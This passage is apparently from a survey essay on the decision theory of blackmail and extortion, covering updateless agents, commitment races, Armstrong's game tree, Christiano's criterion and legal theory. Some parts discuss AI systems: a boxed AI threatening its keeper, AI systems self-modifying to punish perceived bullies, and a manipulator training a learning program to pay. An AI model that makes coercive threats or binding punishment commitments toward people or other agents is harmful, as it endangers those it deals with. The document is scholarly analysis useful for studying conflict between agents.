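The ability to predict people can therefore be a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that if only one side can predict the other, the side that can't predict benefits, because its opponent can see its commitments. When a blackmailer reads Bob's mind, Bob in effect moves first. She can try to regain the first move by committing to ignore what she reads. A commenter discussing another thought experiment, in which an AI locked in a box threatens its keeper, observed that the AI can commit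 after the keeper does, as long as it hasn't yet learned his decision. But if he has already decided to refuse, the AI has bound itself to carry out a threat that gains it nothing.

One person in that discussion suggested that if victims can commit to refusing, blackmailers can commit to deciding whom to threaten without considering how each victim will respond. Another replied that making yourself immune to blackmail is different from binding yourself to blackmail people on whom it doesn't work.

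The opposite view appears in a discussion about a mayor with many secrets, who has himself hypnotised so that he can never give in to blackmail. On election night, a crime boss sends him a video of himself being hypnotised to blackmail the mayor whether or not the mayor has been hypnotised. One reply treats the two men as programs that each output 0 or 1. The logic doesn't distinguish the blackmailer's program from the mayor's, so any general argument that the mayor can protect himself would also show that the boss can get his money.

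The payoffs are asymmetrical even if the programs are symmetrical. Being a refuser costs Bob nothing if nobody threatens him, while being bound to threaten people costs Alice $500 every time she meets a refuser. This favours refusing as long as few blackmailers are bound to threaten. If most are, each refusal costs Bob $10,000 and each payment only $1,000, so he would rather be a payer. There are therefore two stable arrangements. In one, nearly everybody refuses and threats aren't worth making. In the other, blackmailers threaten everyone and nearly everyone pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise finds no obvious solution, even if both sides can read each other's source code.

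There are still reasons to hope for the first arrangement. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who favoured ignoring threats and keeping promises in a world where people can see each other's intentions. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds an argument about the blackmailer's own choice. Suppose an updateless agent was originally as likely to be Alice as Bob, and thinks that other people will decide as she does. The payments cancel out on average, but each threat carried out destroys $10,500. She may therefore choose never to threaten anyone, even if she turns out to be Alice. As in counterfactual mugging, she gives up money to do better in a position she might have been in.

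### A blackmailer who enjoys the harm

Schwarz's proud victim would refuse to pay because she wanted to refuse. Pruss (2015) explores a model in which every commitment works this way, by changing your utility function.

Alice could do this too. Suppose she comes to enjoy ruining people as much as she would enjoy gaining $700. Pressing the button costs her $500, so each press now leaves her better off by the equivalent of $200, and she would press it even with no hope of being paid. Her demand for $1,000 has become an offer to give up something she enjoys. If Bob responds to offers but not to threats, he would apparently have to pay.

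A commenter in *semi open thread blackmail* asks what the other person would do if you were a rock, which is much the same test as the one for Nozick's slave owner. A carmaker has agreed to make a car for £100. He threatens to paint it green, which costs £150, instead of black, which costs £1, unless the customer gives him another £10. If the customer were a rock, the carmaker would have no reason to use green paint, so his demand is blackmail. By this test, Alice's demand now doesn't count as blackmail, because she would willingly ruin a victim who responded to threats no more than a rock does.

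But before she changed, Alice cared only about money, so if everyone had been a rock, she would have had no reason to acquire a taste that costs her $500 whenever she indulges it. By her old preferences, the change is worthwhile only if more than a third of people pay her, the same threshold as for the blanket threat. FAWS's exception for blackmailers who modified themselves applies to her too.

If nobody else is watching, Bob should pay a person who was always cruel, because she would ruin anyone who gave her nothing. If he can't tell how the people he meets became cruel, he needs to estimate how many of them would have stayed harmless if he and others who reason as he does always refused to pay. If the harm is ten times the payment, refusing is the better policy only if more than nine in ten would have stayed harmless.

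### Commitment races

If each side benefits from committing before it learns about the other, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this can end badly. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their options maliciously. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. When two of them play Chicken, they drive towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, provided the other driver notices in time.

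As in FAWS's answer, "first" refers to what an agent knows when it commits, not to clock time. An agent is too late if it has already learned of the other's commitment. It may learn enough just by thinking hard about how the other will behave, so it has a reason to commit before thinking very much. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, so agents would want to do it as early as possible.

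The worst results come when both sides commit without knowing about each other. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the systems have $100 to divide and one of them has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about $33 to the system with the limit and $67 to the other. If each has adopted the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about $117, so each sees the other as a bully and neither can back down.

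In February 2024, Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, argued that updateless agents might not avoid all this, even though they choose good policies in advance. Suppose you plan to watch the other driver and go straight only if she swerves. If she finds out, she will go straight and you will swerve. Letting your choice depend on hers gives her control over it. If you ignore what she does, she loses that control, but you may crash. Soto thinks every agent faces this trade-off, and that an updateless agent resolves it using the probabilities it started with. Agents that start with different probabilities can then make commitments that clash.

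This could happen to Alice and Bob. Suppose that everyone in Bob's position refuses a threat that Alice could still withdraw, so she makes nothing unless she binds herself to carry it out. She thinks that half of them would pay if she did, and that the others never pay. Binding herself is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $500 = $250 per person. Bob thinks that 95% of people in Alice's position would first check whether he ever pays, and would leave him alone if he didn't, while the other 5% threaten everyone. If he never pays, he expects to lose 0.05 × $10,000 = $500. If he pays people who have bound themselves, they will all bind themselves and he will lose $1,000. So Alice binds herself to threaten him and Bob binds himself to refuse. She loses $500 and he loses $10,000, although each chose the best policy by their own probabilities.

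Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use, the other side can influence that decision whenever it depends on what the agent has learned. If it doesn't depend on that, the agent is simply being updateless. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can always respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide which information the response should depend on, and may get this wrong.

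They also disagree about whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto points out that greater intelligence would also help each agent outwit the other. Getting better at the board game Go helps you beat a human, but not a copy of yourself.

A commenter proposed a compromise for Chicken. You try to agree on a random choice of who swerves, but if the other driver has already committed to going straight, you go straight too, just often enough to make her regret committing. This is the same idea as refusing blackmail two thirds of the time, and it deters a driver who checks your policy before committing. Soto asked why you would still want to go straight once you knew that she would. Another proposal tries to slow the race to commit by making every commitment wait for a fixed period before it becomes binding,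 so that agents can see what others have committed to and withdraw.

Later posts that link to *The Commitment Races problem* include *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, and a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, published in April 2026. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents deal with each other that leaves none of them worse off, however the original conflict would have gone. Soto had suggested teaching new AI systems about such methods before they make any commitments. For instance, Bob might arrange to respond to threats against some worthless tokens exactly as he would respond to threats against his savings, if Alice agreed to threaten only the tokens. She would be paid as often as before.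 If she had committed to carrying out her threat and he had committed to refusing, she would destroy the tokens and he would keep his $10,000.

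## Photographers, noisy neighbours and protection rackets

Alice clearly engineered Bob's losing branch by threatening to press her button. In everyday disputes, the two sides often disagree about who made whom worse off. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong uses a game tree to separate extortion from trade, and explains why people who accept the tree still disagree about particular cases.

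### Armstrong's game tree

The extorter moves first. She can leave things as they are, which Armstrong calls the default, or she can make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if he resists, she carries out the threat or backs down. With Alice and Bob's sums, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Default, no threat | $0 | $0 |
| Bob surrenders | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
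| Bob resists, Alice backs down | $0 | $0 |
| Bob resists, Alice presses the button | −$500 | −$10,000 |

Armstrong sets four conditions for extortion, and this example meets them all:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down or never threatening.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

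Without the last condition, ordinary bargaining would look much like extortion. A buyer who threatens to walk away unless the price comes down also makes a threat, but if he carries it out, the seller is only back where she started. Fairness is not one of the conditions. Armstrong points out that you can extort fair treatment from someone, and that many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion on some views of the default.

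Changing the default can change the classification even if the other payoffs stay the same. If Bob's $10,000 was about to vanish anyway, and Alice could save it for $1,000, she would be selling him a rescue.

People can easily disagree about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought it was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought countries could by default station missiles with their allies, as the United States did in Turkey. When a company wants to cut pay, the union's default is the pay its members have always had, while management's is a company that makes a profit. A negotiator can also try to shift the default, for instance by saying that he likes your terms but may not be able to control his army.

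In Armstrong's hardest case, one person has water, another has food, and both will die unless they trade. If death is the default, someone who meets a demand for nearly everything they have is still better off. But neither person would let that default happen. Armstrong thinks that norms settle many defaults, and that agreeing on a default matters more than finding exactly the right one. In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he repeats that little besides the choice of default separates extortion from an offer to trade.

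### When others expect you to pay

Someone may not need an agreed default to decide whether to pay. In the discussion under his post *Implicit extortion*, Paul Christiano suggests considering how other people's expectations affect you. You are worse off if they expect you to pay extorters and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners.

A commenter found this unclear, since people only pay when they expect to gain by it. He asked how to classify three demands: $5 or you don't get this hamburger, $60 or I lock your storage unit, and a daily tip or I take less care over your latte. By Christiano's criterion the hamburger is trade, because people open cafés where they expect customers. The $60 demand is trade if it comes from a storage company, which rented you the unit because it expected you to pay, but not if it comes from a stranger who brought a padlock for the same reason. The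 answer for the latte depends on how the barista treats customers she never expects to tip. If she makes them a good latte and is careless only with people she hopes to train, the regulars who give in face the threat only because she expects them to tip.

The commenter also argued that rain "threatens" to soak you unless you carry an umbrella. Christiano answered that whether it rains doesn't depend on how you would respond, which is also true of Omega's coin.

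The criterion works best when we apply it to the specific terms of a deal. The person with the food is better off if the person with the water expects her to trade, but worse off if he expects her to give up nine tenths of her food. One deal can therefore be partly trade and partly extortion.

### The neighbour

Suppose your neighbour plays loud music every night, which bothers you as much as losing $50, and offers to stop for $10 a night. He might play it because he loves it, or only because he hopes you will pay him to stop. Either way, you can put up with the noise or pay $10 for silence. But if he expected you never to pay, he would keep playing if he loved the music, and would have no reason to play if he only wanted the money. So you should pay him if he loves the music, and refuse if he only wants the money and can tell that you would refuse.

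Many neighbours are somewhere in between. Suppose yours plays every night if you pay, and fewer nights if you don't. Paying costs you $70 a week. If he would play two nights a week for his own pleasure, refusing costs you $100 a week, so you should pay. If he would play only one night, refusing costs you $50, so you should refuse. He has the same mixture of motives in both cases.

Robert Nozick discusses a similar neighbour, who plans to put up an ugly building, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If the neighbour really wants the building, Nozick calls paying him to drop it a productive exchange. If he made the plan only so that you would pay him to drop it, the exchange is unproductive. By Nozick's test, an exchange is unproductive if it leaves you no better off than if the seller had nothing to do with you, and you would be no worse off if everyone knew that such deals were impossible.

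The second part is close to Christiano's criterion, but it is easy to misapply. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, argues that whether it is met depends on whether the blackmailer is bluffing. If he sincerely intends to reveal your secret unless you pay, he might also reveal it if he couldn't sell his silence, so you may gain from being able to buy it. But a blackmailer can sincerely intend to carry out a threat he would never have made without hope of payment. The mechanical blackmailer's program was certain to publish unless the victim paid, yet she would not have started it if nobody could pay her. We therefore need to know what a blackmailer would do if nobody could buy her silence, and we can't infer that from her sincerity.

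Some philosophers would object to the music lover's offer as well. According to the notes on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorr considers it coercive for Smith to ask Jones for a fee to change Smith's television habits, which Jones strongly disapproves of. You could agree with Gorr that your neighbour's offer is coercive and still be better off accepting it.

A railway can resemble both neighbours at once. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* mentions nineteenth-century companies that fitted third-class carriages with deliberately uncomfortable benches to sell second-class tickets. The passengers were better off than they would have been without the railway. But the companies made the benches hard because they expected some passengers to pay more for softer ones, so the extra fare is like the $10 for silence.

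### Four photographers

Armstrong's best-known series of cases begins with a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells the pictures to them. Suppose he asks for $1,000, and publication would be as bad for the couple as losing $10,000. If he follows couples only to sell them their pictures, he has no reason to follow a couple he knows will refuse. By the ratio test for blackmail, refusing is better if he follows couples who refuse less than a tenth as often as couples who pay.

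Now suppose he was photographing something else and the couple happened to be in the shot. Their willingness to pay didn't lead him to take the picture, but it might still lead him to threaten them with it. If he would otherwise delete the picture, the threat is extortion, even though he got the picture by chance. If a magazine would give him $300 for it, he gives up that money by keeping it private, and the couple are better off if he expects them to make him an offer.

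Armstrong asks whether it matters if the photographer's fee is unreasonable. Nozick says that a writer whose research turns up a secret may charge the subject for the royalties lost by leaving it out, but not the most that the subject would pay. This suggests a fee of $300 for the photographer. The difference also matters to the couple, because they lose $300 instead of $10,000 if he expects them to pay no more than $300, but he will ask for $9,000 if he expects them to pay anything up to that amount.

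In the third case, the photographer works in places where couples often meet, to earn extra money. Suppose he sends all his pictures to the magazine unless somebody pays him not to, and spends four days in five in the park if couples pay. If he would spend one day in five there anyway, because the light is good, refusing only reduces the risk to a quarter of what it was, and couples should pay the $1,000. If he would otherwise go there only one day in twenty, refusing reduces the risk to a sixteenth of what it was, and they should refuse. The right choice depends on how much their money changes his habits, which we can't learn just from the fact that he wants it.

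In Armstrong's last example, the photographers don't choose their location with couples in mind. But those who work elsewhere change jobs because they can't make a profit, so only the ones near the trysts are left. Suppose ten photographers a year happen to set up in the park. Each catches five couples a year in the background, and publishes every picture unless somebody pays $1,000 to have it left out.

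If couples pay, each photographer stays in business for twenty years, so there are eventually 200 photographers, and 1,000 couples a year lose $1 million in total. If couples refuse, each photographer gives up after a year, so there are never more than ten, and 50 couples a year lose $500,000 in total. Refusing is therefore the better policy for couples as a group, although no photographer set out to harm them.

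The photographers don't need to expect payment either. It keeps them in business whether or not anyone foresaw it, so we have to extend Christiano's criterion to the effects of paying. It also matters whether we apply the criterion to one couple or to all of them. As with Alice's blanket threat, a couple whose decision has no connection with anyone else's can't close a studio by refusing, and would do better to pay $1,000 than lose $10,000.

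### Insurers and rackets

An insurer and a protection racketeer both ask a shopkeeper for money because her shop might burn down. The insurer may describe the fire vividly, but he doesn't have to start fires to sell insurance. The racketeer has to burn some shops, or at least convince people that he would. Nozick regards protective services as productive but a protection racket as unproductive, because the racketeer sells only his own restraint.

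Suppose that an insurer and a racketeer each want $1,200 a year from a shopkeeper whose shop is worth $100,000, and that the racketeer burns down one in ten of the shops whose owners refuse. Once he has made his demand, refusing costs her $10,000 on average, so she may think $1,200 is worth paying. But if streets where shopkeepers refuse get less than 12% as many visits from him as streets where they pay, refusing is the better policy. Refusing insurance would not make an electrical fire less likely, so she has no similar reason to turn down the insurer.

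A racketeer may also never mention a price. In *Implicit extortion*, Christiano describes a manipulator who does harm whenever the target fails to do what he wants. In his example, the manipulator repeatedly asks a program that learns by trial and error for $100, and whenever it refuses, he spends $500 to cause it $150 of trouble. The program learns that paying is cheaper, and from then on refuses only one time in ten, as an experiment. Over ten requests, he collects $900 and spends $500, for a profit of $400. By the formula for Alice's blanket threat, he makes a profit as long as the program pays more than five times in six.

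Teaching the program to pay could be expensive, because at first it refuses often. Christiano suggests that the manipulator could start with rewards, sending back $20 for every $10 he receives, and gradually replace them with punishments. The program learns only that paying goes better than not paying. People can also miss this kind of manipulation. A company whose customers get angry every time it changes a product may not know that a rival is organising the anger.

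An updateless agent is vulnerable here too. It refuses extorters because it knows that paying attracts them, but it can't apply this reasoning if it mistakes the harm for bad luck. In practice, recognising extortion may therefore matter as much as having the right policy towards it.

### The case for looking at intention

Blackmail law puts a lot of weight on purpose, partly because it is hard to say what else the crime consists of. In *Blackmail*, Ginsburg and Shechtman (1993) imagine someone who has photographed a temperance campaigner drinking whiskey. He may legally send the picture to a newspaper, but he may not offer to keep it private for money. In *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*, Dominiak and Wysocki (2025) call it a paradox that asking for money and threatening to do something lawful are each legal, but combining them is a crime. Some libertarians, including Murray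 Rothbard and Walter Block, conclude that blackmail should be legal.

Ginsburg and Shechtman describe how English judges disagreed about whether you may charge for not doing something you have a right to do. Lord Justice Scrutton thought you may, and gave the example of a landowner who takes £1,000 not to build a house that would spoil his neighbour's view. The House of Lords thought that this rule would protect ordinary blackmailers, and held that a person making such a demand must have some legitimate purpose beyond getting the money. On that basis it cleared a trade association that let dealers who broke its price rules pay to stay off a blacklist.

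Someone's purpose is good evidence of what they would do to people who refuse. An association that wants to protect its prices will blacklist a dealer who won't pay, but a landowner who never wanted a house won't build one if refused. The list of criminal threats in the American Model Penal Code ends with a similar clue, covering any other harm "which would not benefit the actor". Someone who gains nothing from a harm usually has no reason to inflict it on a person who was never going to pay.

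A critic could say that purpose matters more than this. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) describes two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with drug trafficking and later offer him a lesser charge. One has a strong case and thinks of the bargain only after bringing the charge. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second offer is coercive. He acknowledges that the prosecutors also differ in what they would have done if no bargain had been possible, but says we can't identify this difference without referring to their intentions.

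He is right that we usually explain what people would have done by what they intended. But we could also check the records for how often each prosecutor charges suspects whose lawyers never bargain. And with the last photographers, the number of victims depends on payment although nobody intended it to, so we can't always replace the question about frequency with one about intention.

Zimmerman doesn't rely on intention alone. He also requires that the person making the offer keeps you from something better. If a factory owner kidnaps you, leaves you on his island and offers you a bad job, he coerces you. If a rival owner finds you on the beach and offers the same job, he only exploits you. This distinction also makes sense as advice about which offers to refuse. The kidnapper might have left you at home if he had expected you to refuse, but if only the rival wanted to hire you, refusing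 couldn't have kept you off the island.

The strongest reason to care about intention for its own sake is moral. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, thinks the hardest cases of blackmail remain crimes because people feel that someone whose motivating purpose is to do harm is culpable, even if he reasonably believes the harm is the lesser evil. Westen regards this as a misuse of an idea that is valid elsewhere in criminal law. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, argues instead that a person who threatens to beat you up wrongs you by making it your responsibility to ensure that she behaves as she ought to anyway.

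Either view could justify blaming the first photographer more than the last ones. Neither gives the couple a reason to treat two photographers differently if the same policy would have the same effects on both. The couple's policy also shouldn't depend on who first proposes payment, though the law draws that distinction. Dominiak and Wysocki note that it is legal for the person with the secret to offer money for silence first. But if photographers learn that couples will come to them with $1,000, they have as much reason to follow couples as if they had to ask for the money.

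### Whether "blackmail" is only a verdict

Nesov suspects that "blackmail" only names our decision not to cooperate, partly because of a doubt about the default that he raises in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. Once someone has threatened you, the default can no longer happen, so it is unclear why you should compare anything with it. But without a default, not doing harm looks the same as doing good, and a stranger who doesn't blow up your car would seem to have done you a favour.

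Christiano's criterion answers much of this. The two noisy neighbours offer identical payoffs at the door, but they differ in how often they would play if they expected you to refuse. You could discover this difference before deciding whether to pay, though Nesov is right that you can't infer it from the payoffs alone.

He also worried, when a commenter suggested that you refuse blackmail to discourage it, that the category might then be "a trivial restating of the decision". It would be if "extortion" meant any demand that it is better policy to refuse. But Christiano's criterion is whether other people's expectation that you will pay makes you worse off, and that expectation can make you worse off even when you should pay.

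The mechanical blackmailer who is right 99% of the time threatens people because she expects them to pay, so her demand is extortion, but she makes too many mistakes for refusing to be the better policy. When a demand is extortion, a reputation for paying would hurt you, but you still need the ratio test to decide whether to refuse.

Someone who judges acts only by what she now knows still faces Nesov's question about the default. She can agree that the second neighbour is an extorter and still pay him the $10 if her answer tonight won't affect what he does tomorrow.
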